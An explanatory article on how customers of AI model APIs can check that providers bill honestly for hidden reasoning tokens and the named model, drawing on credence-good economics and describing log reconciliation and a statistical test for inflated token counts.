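# Checking whether an AI API provider delivers the model and the reasoning it bills for

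## What an API customer is billed for and cannot see

A large language model is a program that generates text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell access to their models through an application programming interface (API). The customer's software sends a request to a model on the company's servers, the model produces a reply, and the company charges for the amount of text in both. Many current models also write out lengthy reasoning before they answer. Providers charge for this reasoning at the same rate as for the answer, but these three companies do not show it in full. The customer therefore cannot count the reasoning it pays for, and it also cannot inspect the model that produced it. Economists call such a service a credence good, meaning that the buyer cannot judge its quantity or quality even after using it.

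### From prompt to invoice

Providers bill by the token, a piece of text, often part of a word, that the model reads or writes as one unit. A program called a tokenizer splits each prompt into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. Anthropic's *Pricing* gives about 2,500 tokens for an average web page of 10 kilobytes, or roughly four characters per token. This ratio is only a guide, because vocabularies differ between models and a tokenizer can split the same text in more than one way. For example, the same text-editing tool definition takes up 745 input tokens on Claude 4.6 and earlier models and 974 on later ones, a difference that a change of tokenizer would explain.

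The input count also includes text that the customer did not write. When a request allows the model to use tools, Anthropic's API inserts instructions into the input. These add 286 tokens on Claude Opus 5.5, or about 6,600 in total if the request declares Anthropic's browser toolset. Anthropic publishes these figures, so customers can allow for them.

The model generates reasoning tokens before its answer. It produces both the same way, one token at a time, and providers bill both as output. According to OpenAI's guide to reasoning models, a response can use anywhere from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens, depending on the problem. Customers can adjust an "effort" setting and cap the total, but they cannot fix the number in advance. OpenAI also offers a "pro" mode, in which the model does more work for a single answer, and bills for all of it at the model's standard rates.

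The customer receives a usage record with each answer. *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) includes one from OpenAI's o4-mini, for a question about the speed of a ship. It lists 130 prompt tokens and 2,950 completion tokens, of which 2,624 were reasoning. The visible answer accounts for the other 326, so the customer never saw 89% of the billed output. The record also includes the model name and a field for a "fingerprint" of the system configuration, which was empty here. Both the token counts and the model name are the provider's own report of what happened on its servers.

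Providers lay out these records differently. OpenAI includes reasoning tokens in the output total and itemizes them underneath, whereas Google reports them in a separate field, `thoughtsTokenCount`, and charges for that figure plus the ordinary output count. Sometimes the breakdown is missing. One user of Google's developer forum, in *No access to reasoning_tokens via Gemini API's OpenAI compatible layer*, reported 15 prompt tokens, 18 completion tokens and a total of 175, leaving 142 tokens unlabeled. In *GPT-oss-120b Reasoning Tokens Not Counted in Responses API Usage Statistics*, a customer of the hosting company Groq reported being able to read the reasoning text even though the reasoning count was zero. Both are single user reports, and they point to gaps in reporting, not to false charges.

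The provider calculates the charge by applying a rate to each category of token and adding the results, as OpenAI explains in a help article. If reasoning uses up the customer's output limit before the model produces any visible text, the API returns an incomplete response with no answer, and the customer still pays for the input and the reasoning. OpenAI advises new users to reserve at least 25,000 tokens for reasoning and output.

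### What the documentation states about hidden reasoning

As of late 2026, under all three companies' terms, customers pay for the full reasoning, however much of it they see.

Anthropic is the most explicit provider, stating in *Thinking* that no setting returns the model's raw reasoning. Customers can request a summary written by a different model or receive an empty field, which is the default on Anthropic's newer models. The charge is the same either way, and Anthropic warns that the billed output count does not match the tokens visible in the response. In *Updated Anthropic model comparison table*, Willison first took this to mean that customers could no longer estimate costs from the returned token counts, then realized that the mismatch is between those counts and the visible text. Customers can still predict their invoice from the returned counts, but they have nothing to check those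 counts against.

Google states in its guide that it bases the price on the full thoughts, although the API outputs only a summary. Google's *Gemini 생각*, the Korean edition of a newer guide, describes that summary as an optional field that can come back empty. OpenAI does not expose raw reasoning tokens and supplies a summary only on request. In a help article on usage, OpenAI cautions that the length of a reply does not show how many tokens were consumed, and points to the reasoning count as part of the explanation. A customer cannot work out the bill by measuring the summary in any of these cases.

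Customers often receive the reasoning in a form they cannot read. Anthropic and Google attach an encrypted "signature" to it, and OpenAI returns encrypted reasoning items when a customer opts out of having responses stored. The customer's software sends this material back on the next turn so that the model can continue from its earlier reasoning. On models that keep earlier reasoning in the conversation, Anthropic then bills the same tokens again, this time as input.

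### An illustrative bill

For example, a request might use 1,000 input tokens, 8,000 reasoning tokens and 500 tokens for the visible answer, with input priced at $4 per million tokens and output at $20 per million.

| Item | Tokens | Price per million | Charge | Share of bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 1,000 | $4 | $0.004 | 2% |
| Visible answer | 500 | $20 | $0.010 | 6% |
| Hidden reasoning | 8,000 | $20 | $0.160 | 92% |
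| Total | 9,500 | | $0.174 | 100% |

Anthropic currently charges these prices for Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI listed the same prices for GPT-5.6 Sol in September 2026 as a promotional rate. The total would be $0.435 with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, at $10 for input and $50 for output, and $0.087 with GPT-6 Sol, at $2 and $10. Output costs five times as much as input for all of these models, so reasoning accounts for 92% of the total in every case.

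Suppose the provider reports 10,000 reasoning tokens when the model generated 8,000. The charge rises by $0.04 (23%) to $0.214 for the same 500-token answer. Over a million such requests, the difference is $40,000. If the conversation continues, each later turn that carries the original 8,000 tokens forward costs another $0.032 at the full input price, or $0.0016 if the API reads them from its cache.

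The example assumes 16 reasoning tokens for each token of answer. The ship problem above had a ratio of 8, and in *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured averages between 25 and 46 for OpenAI's o1, o3, o3-mini and o4-mini. Those models are old, and current ones use fewer tokens on easy requests, so a customer with simple work may see a much smaller share of reasoning tokens. For hard problems, the assumption looks moderate.

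### Who stands between the customer and the model

On the shortest route, a customer's request goes directly to the developer, the company that trained the model. The developer sees the prompt, the reasoning and the answer, chooses which model runs, and counts the tokens it bills for.

Many companies instead buy through a cloud host such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Anthropic says that on some platforms the cloud company operates the service and sends the invoice, while on others Anthropic operates it and bills through the cloud company's marketplace. The marketplace bill shows a single line of "Claude Consumption Units" at one cent each. The request in the table would come to 17.4 units, combined with the customer's other usage from that hour, and the breakdown is only in Anthropic's console. Customers who buy through a cloud host can't see the full reasoning either. AWS's *Extended thinking*,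 a guide for people who use Claude through Amazon, repeats Anthropic's terms that customers are charged for all the reasoning tokens and that the billed count won't match the tokens they see. Whoever operates the servers controls the hardware and the serving software, and so has some control over what the customer gets.

An open-weight host runs a model whose parameters, or weights, the developer has published. The host sees everything and chooses how to run the model, but it has little reason to hide the reasoning, since anyone with enough hardware can download the same weights and generate the same kind of reasoning. A customer who does so has a reference copy to check the host's model against.

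A relay resells or forwards access to other companies' models. According to OpenRouter's *Reasoning Tokens*, its relay translates providers' different reasoning settings into a common format, charges for reasoning as output, and lets customers leave reasoning out of the response. A relay can read every prompt and answer that passes through it, and could technically alter the model name, settings or usage figures. With closed models, it can see no more of the hidden reasoning than the customer can. Its customers therefore depend on the developer to count reasoning tokens correctly and on the relay to report that count accurately. Unofficial relays, sometimes called shadow APIs, may have no agreement with the developer.

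Any of these parties could practice model substitution, which means answering with a model or version other than the one named and billed, without telling the customer. The replacement may be a smaller model, or the named model after quantization, which stores the model's numbers at lower precision. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up about 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per number and 35 at 4 bits, so the 4-bit version runs on fewer chips, but its output is sometimes worse. Running the model at 4 bits is substitution if the host advertises full precision, but not if it openly sells the 4-bit version as a cheaper product.

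Substitution differs from ordinary routing, the practice of sending requests to different models, in that the provider doesn't disclose it. OpenAI, for instance, lists `gpt-daybreak-blue-latest` as an alias that currently points to GPT-5.6 Sol, and says that its model and price will change over time. Finout, a vendor of cost-management software, says that Anthropic diverts requests that trip certain safety filters on Claude Fable 5 to the cheaper Claude Opus 4.8, notifies the user and charges the Opus rate. The same diversion would be substitution if Anthropic gave no notice and charged the Fable price.

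### Why providers hide the reasoning

The best documented motive for hiding reasoning is to prevent copying. A competitor can train its own model on the outputs of a better one, a technique called distillation, and detailed reasoning makes good training material. OpenAI removes stored reasoning from a conversation when, for example, the customer switches to another model family or organization, and describes this as one of its safeguards against distillation. On several recent Claude models, an attempt to get the model to include its internal reasoning in the answer may be refused under the category "reasoning_extraction".

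The other reason providers give for hiding reasoning is safety. Anthropic says it summarizes reasoning to prevent misuse, and it redacts some passages entirely for safety. Sun and colleagues add, in *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills*, that exposed reasoning can help attackers devise jailbreaks, prompts that defeat a model's safeguards. They also note that raw reasoning is wordy and full of false starts, and that hiding it lets a provider change models, prompts or tools without disrupting the customer's software. This would also let a provider substitute a different model without the customer noticing.

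Privacy is a weaker argument for concealment, because reasoning about a customer's prompt draws largely on the customer's own data. Privacy does matter for encryption, since OpenAI's encrypted reasoning items let organizations continue a conversation without allowing OpenAI to retain their data.

Together, these are serious reasons to withhold the text of the reasoning, but they are much weaker reasons not to let someone verify its length, which providers already disclose.

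### Three questions about one bill

Sun and colleagues express the provider's temptation as a formula. Leaving out a matching term for tool calls, the extra profit on a request is

P = N̂ · q − N · q̌

where N̂ is the number of tokens on the bill, N the number actually generated, q the unit value of a token from the named model and q̌ the unit value of a token from the model that ran. When the count is true and the model is the right one, P is zero. Raising N̂ or lowering q̌ makes it positive. The authors present this as a description of incentives, and it is no evidence that any provider has acted on them.

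Two of the three questions a customer needs to ask follow from the formula. They are whether the billed tokens were generated and whether the named model generated them. In the table's example, 2,000 invented tokens would add 23% to the charge. Substituting a cheaper model could involve far more money. For a request of this size, Anthropic's small model, Claude Haiku 5.5, costs one fortieth as much as Opus 5.5, so the same token counts would cost less than half a cent at Haiku prices.

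Customers also cannot see whether the tokens were needed. In *CoIn*, a proposal for auditing hidden reasoning, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) distinguish a plainly false count from what they call adaptive inflation, in which the provider pads real reasoning with repeated or irrelevant text. The same group's position paper includes a subtler version, in which the provider adds an instruction such as "think as many steps as you can" and the model the customer is billed for then generates thousands of genuine but useless tokens. Checks on the token count and the model's identity would not detect this.

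The answers are independent, so a provider could run the right model and still inflate the token count. An accurate log on the provider's servers would show which model ran and how many tokens it generated, but not how many the task required. Even an honest provider could only estimate that number, because the same prompt can produce reasoning of different lengths on different runs.

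## Why hidden reasoning and model identity are credence goods

Patients and car owners have long had the same difficulty with their bills. A driver whose car runs again after a repair cannot tell whether it needed a new part, or even whether the mechanic fitted one. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) introduced the term "credence good" for such services. Economists already distinguished search goods, such as clothes, which buyers can judge before paying, from experience goods, such as wine, which buyers can judge only by using them. Buyers cannot judge a credence good even by using it. Darby and Karni wrote that someone renting specialized knowledge "can evaluate only the results and not the procedure" (quoted in Schwarz's 2020 lecture slides, *Credence Goods*).

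Economists now use "credence good" both for a good whose buyer does not know what quality he needs and for one whose buyer cannot observe what he received, even after consuming it. Hidden reasoning fits both senses, since the customer knows neither how much reasoning the task required nor how much the model produced. Model identity fits mainly the second, since a customer may have good reasons for choosing Claude Opus 5.5 and still not know whether that model answered.

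### Overcharging, overtreatment and undertreatment

*On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) presents a widely used model. A customer has either a minor or a major problem and does not know which. A cheap treatment fixes only the minor problem, while an expensive one fixes either. The expert diagnoses the problem, provides a treatment and names the charge. If a major problem gets the cheap treatment, the treatment fails, and the customer learns what he needed and what he got. In the other three combinations of problem and treatment, he is equally satisfied and does not find out.

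Dulleck and Kerschbamer call this last case undertreatment. Overtreatment is providing an expensive treatment for a minor problem, where the extra benefit is smaller than the extra cost. Overcharging is providing the cheap treatment and billing for the expensive one. It moves money from the customer to the expert without wasting any work, but it does harm in the long run if customers put off repairs because of what they paid last time.

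A provider overcharges when it bills for tokens the model never generated, including filler it pasted into the reasoning. A provider that secretly instructs the model to think longer is overtreating the customer instead, because the model does generate the extra tokens. If a customer sets the effort to maximum for an easy question, the customer causes the overtreatment.

Swapping in a cheaper model at the named model's price is always overcharging, because the customer pays for a model they did not get. It is also undertreatment if the cheaper model fails a task that the named model would have completed. A small model may sort support tickets as well as a large one, and then the customer loses money but sees nothing wrong with the answers. A customer who watches only for bad answers will therefore catch substitution only on tasks that are too hard for the cheaper model.

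The same terms apply to services in which several models and tools work together on a task. Sun and colleagues describe how a provider could overcharge by reporting model calls that never happened, or overtreat by splitting a task into needlessly small pieces.

### When markets keep experts honest

Dulleck and Kerschbamer show that experts will treat customers honestly, at no extra cost, if the market meets certain conditions:

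- **Homogeneity:** all customers have the same chance of a major problem and place the same value on solving it.
- **Commitment:** once the expert recommends a treatment, the customer goes through with it and does not look elsewhere.
- **Verifiability or liability:** either the customer can prove which treatment he received, or the expert must provide one that solves the problem. One of the two is enough.

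Verifiability rules out overcharging, but an expert will still favor the treatment with the larger margin. Customers who know the prices and costs can work out which one that is, so experts do best by posting prices with the same margin on both treatments, which leaves them no reason to recommend the wrong one. Under liability without verifiability, an expert must solve the problem but nobody can inspect the work, so the expert will use the cheapest sufficient treatment and charge the highest posted price. Customers expect this and look only at that price, so experts end up charging a single price for both treatments.

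API markets meet the commitment condition almost completely. The length of a model's reasoning is determined as it reasons, so diagnosis and treatment happen in one step. To get a second opinion, a customer has to send the prompt to another provider and pay for all the work again.

API customers range from hobbyists to companies with their own testing teams, so they do not meet the homogeneity condition, which Dulleck and Kerschbamer concede no real market satisfies. Dulleck and Kerschbamer mention, as a casual observation, that customers who seem less technically able run a higher risk of unnecessary car repairs. An API provider could likewise be honest with customers that look likely to test it and cheat the rest.

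Customers of closed models mostly lack verifiability. Dulleck and Kerschbamer open their article with the advice to ask the mechanic to put the replaced part in the trunk. The nearest equivalent in an API is the encrypted reasoning returned with the answer, which the customer cannot read. Customers of open-weight hosts are better off because they can run a reference copy of the model. Even full verifiability would not be enough for the equal-margin result, which also assumes that customers know the seller's costs. API customers do not know what a token costs to generate.

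Liability is also weak, since providers charge for the tokens even if the answer is wrong or the model reaches the output limit before answering. A rule that made providers pay for failures would be hard to apply, because even the right model sometimes fails. Dulleck and Kerschbamer raise the same difficulty in medicine, where a failed treatment does not prove that the doctor chose the wrong one.

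The theory predicts that without verifiability or liability, experts always provide the cheap treatment, and customers either pay a price that reflects this or leave the market. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026) gives an example with four experts and four customers. Solving a problem is worth 10 to the customer, the treatments cost 2 and 6, and half of the customers have the major problem. Without either protection, the price falls to 3, every major problem goes unsolved, and the eight participants earn 12 in total, compared with 24 under either protection.

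Under the one-shot model, every API provider would run its smallest AI model, whichever one the customer requested, and prices would fall to match. In the actual market, the request priced earlier costs forty times as much on Claude Opus 5.5 as on Claude Haiku 5.5, and customers keep paying the difference. They may be getting what they pay for, or only trusting that they are. The one-shot model also ignores customers' ability to compare answers over thousands of requests and stop buying.

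### What happens when people play the game

In *The Economics of Credence Goods*, Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter tested the theory in a laboratory in 2011. According to Schwarz, the experiment had 936 participants and used the values and costs from the example above. The experimenters switched four features on or off in every combination: liability, verifiability, competition, and reputation (customers could recognize experts they had dealt with before). Each group played 16 rounds.

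Liability made the market more efficient, as the theory predicts, but verifiability had no effect. Without either protection, customers were also more willing to trade than the theory predicts. Schwarz suggests that they cared mostly about whether the treatment had worked. They traded again in the next round 57% of the time after a sufficient treatment and 32% after an insufficient one. Customers like these punish undertreatment but not overcharging. This suggests that publishing better usage records may not be enough, because somebody still has to read the records and act on them.

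Evidence from real markets supports the same conclusion, though it is harder to interpret. Dulleck and Kerschbamer cite a Swiss study that compared ordinary patients with physicians and their families, who can better judge a recommendation. Ordinary patients were a third more likely to undergo one of seven major operations. The comparison is useful because the two groups differ in what they know, but doctors' families may also be healthier or more wary of surgery. Schwarz cites a field study of dentists in which 28% of recommendations involved overtreatment. Neither figure can be applied to AI providers, but both suggest that overtreatment occurs even in professions whose members can lose their licenses.

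### Hidden action and hidden type

Buyers may not know what kind of seller they are dealing with, or what the seller does. Economists call the first problem hidden type. For example, a relay may be a fraud from the start, or a host may have only a badly quantized copy of the model. Because the type exists before the sale and doesn't change, a buyer can test the seller once and walk away if the result is bad.

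Hidden action, also called moral hazard, arises when the seller can choose after the sale to do something that the buyer cannot observe. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) analyzes API billing this way. The customer delegates a task to the provider, which sees every token the model generates and then decides what to report. The provider alone sets the pricing, whereas in the textbook version the party that delegates the work designs the contract and can make honest reporting the most profitable choice.

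A single test before signing a contract is good evidence about a hidden type but much weaker evidence about hidden actions, because a provider that passes can later change models or send only a tenth of requests to a cheaper one. To guard against hidden actions, the customer needs repeated checks or contract terms that make cheating unprofitable.

### What the tariff rewards

Under a per-token tariff, and leaving aside the cost of concealment, the provider's profit on a request is

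profit = r · N̂ − c · N

where r is the price per token, c is the cost of generating one, and N̂ and N are again the billed and generated token counts. Artola Velasco and colleagues take the cost to be proportional to length, based on published measurements of energy use and their own. An invented token raises only N̂, so it earns the full price r. A needless but genuine token raises both numbers and earns r − c. A provider that nobody can check therefore does better by inventing tokens than by generating useless ones. Dulleck and Kerschbamer reach the same result for mechanics: overtreatment makes sense only when the customer can verify the work. A reliable check on token counts would thus shift the temptation from overcharging to overtreatment.

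A flat subscription reverses most of these incentives. The provider collects a fixed fee F, and its profit is F − c · N, where c is the cost per token and N is the number of tokens generated. Each token reduces profit, so the provider gains by shortening the reasoning or running a cheaper model.

The table compares the two tariffs for a request that needs 8,000 reasoning tokens. The price is $20 per million tokens, as in the earlier example. The generation costs are illustrative assumptions of $5 per million tokens for the named model and $1 per million for the cheaper one.

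| Provider's conduct | Type of cheating | Change in profit, per-token tariff | Change in profit, flat fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bills 2,000 tokens never generated | Overcharging | +$0.040 | none |
| Generates 2,000 needless tokens | Overtreatment | +$0.030 | −$0.010 |
| Runs the cheaper model for the same 8,000 tokens | Overcharging, and undertreatment if it fails | +$0.032 | +$0.032 |
| Stops the reasoning at 4,000 tokens | Undertreatment if the answer fails | −$0.060 | +$0.020 |

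A provider can profit just as much from secretly substituting a cheaper model under a subscription as under per-token pricing, so a customer who switches to a subscription to avoid inflated token counts still has to worry about which model is running.

Health maintenance organizations care for members for a flat fee, which gives them an incentive to find the cheapest treatment that works. Patients in the United States complain that they often get cheap treatment when they need something more expensive. Dulleck and Kerschbamer suggest that relief from legal liability made this problem worse, but also that these organizations may only have stopped prescribing expensive treatments that patients with ordinary insurance would have received without needing them. Similarly, an AI subscriber who notices shorter reasoning can't tell from the length alone whether the provider has cut reasoning the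 task needed.

Many subscriptions charge a fixed monthly fee but limit usage with credits. In 2025, Sun and colleagues found that Manus, a company selling AI agents, charged $19 a month for 1,900 credits, enough for two or three complex tasks. Credits restore the provider's incentive to inflate usage, because the customer runs out sooner and must buy more or wait.

Taxi fares combine a fixed charge with a metered one. The fixed charge gives drivers a reason to finish the ride and find another passenger, which partly offsets the reward for taking a detour. An API provider could similarly charge a fee per request and a lower price per token. Researchers have also proposed charging by the character or by performance, to remove particular incentives to cheat.

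The incentive also depends on how busy the seller is. Dulleck and Kerschbamer recount that Darby and Karni studied overtreatment when experts have spare capacity, and billing for work not done when demand exceeds capacity. By the same reasoning, generating needless tokens would cost an AI provider little when its chips would otherwise sit idle. When the chips are fully booked, each needless token would displace one that another customer would pay for, so billing for tokens that were never generated or using a smaller model would become more attractive.

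### How large the loss has to be

Suppose that a provider gains G by cheating, that the chance of detection is p, and that detection costs the provider L. The loss L includes everything that follows from detection, such as refunds, penalties and lost business. On average, cheating earns G − pL more than honesty does. The provider has no financial reason to cheat if

p · L ≥ G, or equivalently L ≥ G / p.

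A provider that saves $0.05 on each of a million requests by running a cheaper model gains $50,000. If the chance of detection is 20%, cheating loses money on average only if being caught costs the provider more than $250,000. If the chance is 2%, being caught must cost more than $2.5 million.

A refund alone would deter cheating only if detection were certain. If a provider has a 20% chance of being caught and would then only have to return the $50,000, it repays $10,000 on average and keeps the other $40,000.

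By the same formula, partial substitution can be harder to deter than a complete swap. If the provider swaps the model on only a tenth of the requests, its gain falls to $5,000. If the chance of detection fell in proportion, to 2%, the required loss would still be $250,000. But a small fraction of odd answers is hard to distinguish from ordinary variation, so the chance might fall to 1%, which would double the required loss to $500,000. A test's power against partial substitution therefore matters more for deterrence than its power against a complete swap.

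### Whether reputation and competition are enough

One objection is that no sensible company would risk its reputation for a few cents per request. *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (Klein and Leffler, 1981) gives the classic version of this argument. It studies markets in which no court enforces promises and buyers can only threaten to stop buying. The threat works if the seller earns enough from honest business to want to keep it.

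The argument is strong for a large developer. A million requests like the one in the earlier example bring in $174,000. If half of that is margin, a customer who sends a million requests a month is worth $87,000 a month to the developer. Losing that customer for three months would cost more than the $250,000 needed for deterrence. Other customers would also hear of the fraud. If a thousand customers each had an independent 1% chance of noticing, the chance that at least one of them noticed would exceed 99.99%. Systematic fraud would probably also require many employees to stay silent.

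The weak point in the reputation argument is its assumption that customers can notice cheating. Klein and Leffler's example of a quality that is hard to measure is the taste of a hamburger, which a diner can judge after one bite, but an API customer cannot see hidden tokens to count them. The thousand chances of detection are also not independent, because every customer lacks the same information. If none of them can check the count, more customers do not make detection more likely. Reputation therefore protects customers best where they can already see the damage, as when a cheaper model starts failing at their work. It protects them much less against a moderately inflated token count when the answer is good.

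Concern for reputation can also harm customers. Schwarz describes models in which some experts always choose the expensive treatment and future customers can see which treatments past customers received. To distinguish themselves from those experts, honest experts avoid the expensive treatment even for customers who need it. Similarly, a developer worried about being accused of padding might cut reasoning that hard problems require.

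A small relay has less to lose. If it keeps 5% of the same $174,000, its honest margin is $8,700 a month, and the $250,000 equals 29 months of that margin. The relay could also close and reopen under another name. Erlei and Meub explain why, in theory, a known end date undermines honesty. A seller has no reputation to protect in the last round, so buyers expect fraud there. That removes the reason for honesty in the round before, and so on back to the first. A relay that plans to shut down is in this position, although its customers do not know the date. An established relay with a valuable brand is in a position closer to the developer's.

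Competition does not make up for the lack of verification and liability. In Dulleck and Kerschbamer's model, competition keeps sellers honest when customers can verify the treatment, because an expert whose prices reward the wrong treatment loses business. When customers can verify nothing and the expert is not liable, competition drives the price down to the cost of the cheap treatment. A relay that pays for the real model cannot match the price of a rival that secretly runs a smaller one, and customers who compare only prices will choose the rival. In the 2011 experiment, competition lowered prices, but adding reputation made no significant difference.

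Delegating the choice to software may not help. Erlei and Meub had agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.1, since superseded, play both experts and customers. Over 16 rounds, the customer agents looked for low prices and ignored what the margins implied about the experts' incentives. Fraud persisted unless the experimenters instructed the expert agents to care about others, and reputation had small and inconsistent effects. Each repeated condition covered only 15 simulated markets, and a customer's purchasing software could include explicit tests that these agents lacked.

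Online advertisers have faced a similar problem with small partners that had little reputation to lose and could hide fraud well. *Deterring Online Advertising Fraud Through Optimal Payment in Arrears* (Edelman, 2009) proposes that advertisers delay payment. The delay gives them more time to detect fraud, which raises p, and lets them withhold the money if they find it, which raises L. Customers who buy prepaid credit from a relay give up both advantages.

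## Reconciling the bill with what can be counted

A longer payment period helps only customers who have something to check the bill against. They already have their prompts, the visible answers and the usage record that came with each answer, so they can recount part of the bill and check whether the invoice matches the usage records. Neither check covers the hidden reasoning, which made up 92% of the charge in the earlier example. Both are still worth doing first because they take little effort, need no help from the provider and catch plain billing errors as well as some kinds of fraud.

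### Logging and recounting

The customer's software should log every attempt to call the API, including failed ones. Each entry needs the time, the request identifier, the model name in the request and in the reply, the API key, every field of the usage record, and how the attempt ended. Failed attempts matter because many client libraries automatically resend a request after a timeout, and the provider may then process and charge for two requests when the application receives only one answer. The customer should also keep the exact prompts and visible answers, at least for a random sample. If 1% of usage records are wrong, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one.

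Next, the customer recounts the tokens in the text. Open-weight models come with their tokenizers, and OpenAI has published tokenizers for many of its models, so customers can count these tokens on their own computers. Anthropic offers an endpoint that returns a token count for a prompt, but Anthropic also issues the bill, so a match shows that its figures are consistent, not that they are correct.

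For input, it helps to compare prompts of very different lengths and fit a line:

reported count = a + b · customer's count

Here a is a fixed addition and b is a multiplier. Suppose the customer counts 1,000 and 5,000 tokens, and the usage records list 1,286 and 5,286. Then a is 286 and b is 1. Anthropic's published tool instructions for Claude Opus 5.5 would produce this result. If the records list 1,310 and 6,550, a is zero and b is 1.31, and the customer has probably used the wrong tokenizer. Anthropic's text-editing tool definition grew by the same 31% between Claude versions.

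A fixed addition to the input count is normal if the documentation explains it. A multiplier is normal if it appears when the customer moves to a new model, but not if it appears while the model and tokenizer stay the same. Identical requests should have the same input count unless they use a tool, such as web search, that adds retrieved text to the input.

For output, the customer first subtracts the reasoning tokens if the provider includes them in the total, as OpenAI does. In the ship problem, this left 326 tokens for the visible answer. A recount should come close to that figure but may not match it exactly, because an API can strip out formatting markers or convert a tool call into structured data before returning the answer. It is normal for the billed count to exceed the recount by a few tokens per answer. If the gap grows with the length of the answer, the customer should look for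 an explanation.

### Matching the log to the invoice

The usage records should already include the hidden instructions and reflect the provider's own tokenizer, so neither can explain a gap between the log and the invoice. The logged figures multiplied by the provider's prices should match the invoice almost exactly.

Before multiplying, the customer has to separate requests that the provider prices differently. In the earlier example, input read from the cache cost one twentieth of the normal price, so treating all input as fresh would overstate the expected bill. Completed retries count as usage, and so do requests that reached the output limit without producing an answer. Failed requests are harder to classify. If the customer's software stops waiting after a minute, the model may already have generated thousands of tokens, and the provider may charge for them even though the customer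 never received a usage record.

The table shows an invented day of traffic, in which every billable request costs $0.174, as in the earlier example.

| Outcome in the customer's log | Requests | Expected charge |
|---|---|---|
| Completed with an answer | 10,000 | $1,740.00 |
| Second answer caused by an automatic retry | 150 | $26.10 |
| Reached the output limit, no answer | 50 | $8.70 |
| Server error, no usage record | 100 | $0.00 |
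| Total | 10,300 | $1,774.80 |

Suppose the invoice is for $1,792.20, which is $17.40 more than the customer calculated. That is the price of 100 requests, and the log contains 100 server errors, so the customer should ask whether the provider billed for them. Real requests differ in length, so the difference would rarely match this exactly. To trace it, the customer would need the charges broken down by request, or at least by hour, model and API key, which a single-line marketplace bill does not provide.

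Some mismatches have dull causes. The provider may close its billing day in a different time zone, post some usage late or change a promotional price during the month. A colleague may be using an API key that the log does not cover. Other mismatches justify a complaint:

- the same request identifier appears twice on the bill
- the provider charges for an hour in which no key was in use
- the bill includes a model that nobody requested
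- the provider charges the full price for cached input

A software fault could cause any of these, but the customer is entitled to a correction either way.

Matching the log to the invoice cannot catch a provider that inflates the count before it writes the usage record, because the same false number then goes into both documents.

### Why one text can have several token counts

A careful recount of visible text can differ from an honest bill, because the same text can correspond to several token sequences. A tokenizer's vocabulary contains whole words, fragments and single characters, so a word can be split in many ways. A tokenizer encoding finished text follows fixed rules and always splits it the same way. A model writing an answer picks one token after another without applying those rules, so it can produce the same text from a different sequence.

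In *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?*, Artola Velasco and colleagues give the example of a model that answers "Damascus" to a question about the world's oldest city. The model generates two tokens, "Dam" and "ascus". The provider could report four, "Da", "ma", "s" and "cus", and charge twice as much for the same word. Vocabularies usually include every single character, so a provider could claim up to one token per character. At roughly four characters per token, that would quadruple the charge for visible text. The 500-token answer in the illustrative bill would cost $0.040 instead of $0.010, and the total would rise by 17%. Pricing by the character would remove the incentive to overreport tokens.

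Customers could challenge an absurd split if they knew the probability the model gave each possible token at each step. Many providers also prevent their models from choosing very unlikely tokens, which would make some splits impossible. Artola Velasco and colleagues show that finding the longest plausible split is computationally hard, but a dishonest provider does not need the longest one. The researchers built a simple method that splits a few tokens, checks whether the model could plausibly have produced the result, and reports the true sequence if it could not. The extra revenue exceeded the cost of running the method.

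If a customer's recount is 3% below the billed figure, the customer therefore cannot tell from one answer whether the model chose unusual splits or the provider invented them. The difference becomes easier to detect over many answers.

### A running test for inflated counts

In *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models*, Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez (2025) turn the comparison into a statistical test. The auditor needs the prompt, the visible text, the reported token count and access to the model's next-token probabilities.

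The auditor first estimates how many tokens the model would normally use for the text it produced. To do this, the auditor makes the model write the same text several times, each time blocking any token that would depart from it. This gives a set of possible token sequences. Blocking tokens changes how often each sequence comes up, so the auditor weights each one by its probability under the unrestricted model divided by its probability under the restricted one. The weighted average length is

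L = (w₁n₁ + … + wₖnₖ) / (w₁ + … + wₖ)

where nⱼ is the number of tokens in sequence j and wⱼ is its weight. An average of this kind is slightly biased when there are few samples. The auditor therefore draws a random number of samples, about seven in the experiments, and applies a correction that makes the estimate right on average.

The deviation E for a response is the reported count minus the estimate. An honest provider's deviations will be positive for some responses and negative for others, with an average of zero. The auditor combines them in a running statistic M, which starts at 1 and changes with each response i:

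Mᵢ = Mᵢ₋₁ · (1 + λEᵢ)

The small positive number λ determines how much each deviation changes M. If λ is 0.07, a reported count two tokens above the estimate multiplies M by 1.14, and a count two tokens below it multiplies M by 0.86. The auditor flags the provider as soon as M exceeds 1/α, where α is the highest acceptable false-alarm rate. For α = 0.05, the threshold is 20.

M behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with $1 and keeps betting that the provider overreports. If the provider is honest, the bets are fair and the gambler's expected wealth stays at $1, which makes M a martingale. The chance of ever reaching $20 is then at most 1 in 20, because if it were higher, a gambler who stopped at $20 would end with more than $1 on average. This reasoning requires that the gambler can never go into debt, so the auditor has to choose λ small enough to keep 1 + λE from falling below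 zero for an honest provider.

The bound holds even though the auditor checks the result after every response and can stop at any time. With an ordinary test that has a 5% false-alarm rate, an auditor who repeated the test after every response would eventually flag far more than 5% of honest providers.

Artola Velasco and colleagues tried the test on simulated providers running small models from the Llama, Ministral and Gemma families, using short questions from a public chat dataset as prompts. For each model they audited an honest provider 150 times, with up to 100 responses per audit, and M never reached 20. The dishonest providers split up to three tokens per response, some at random and others using the plausibility check. The test caught them within about 70 responses, and sooner when they added more tokens. These results fit the formula. With λ at 0.07 and perfect estimates, M would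 pass 20 after 45 responses with one extra token per response, and after 16 with three. Noise in the estimates slows detection.

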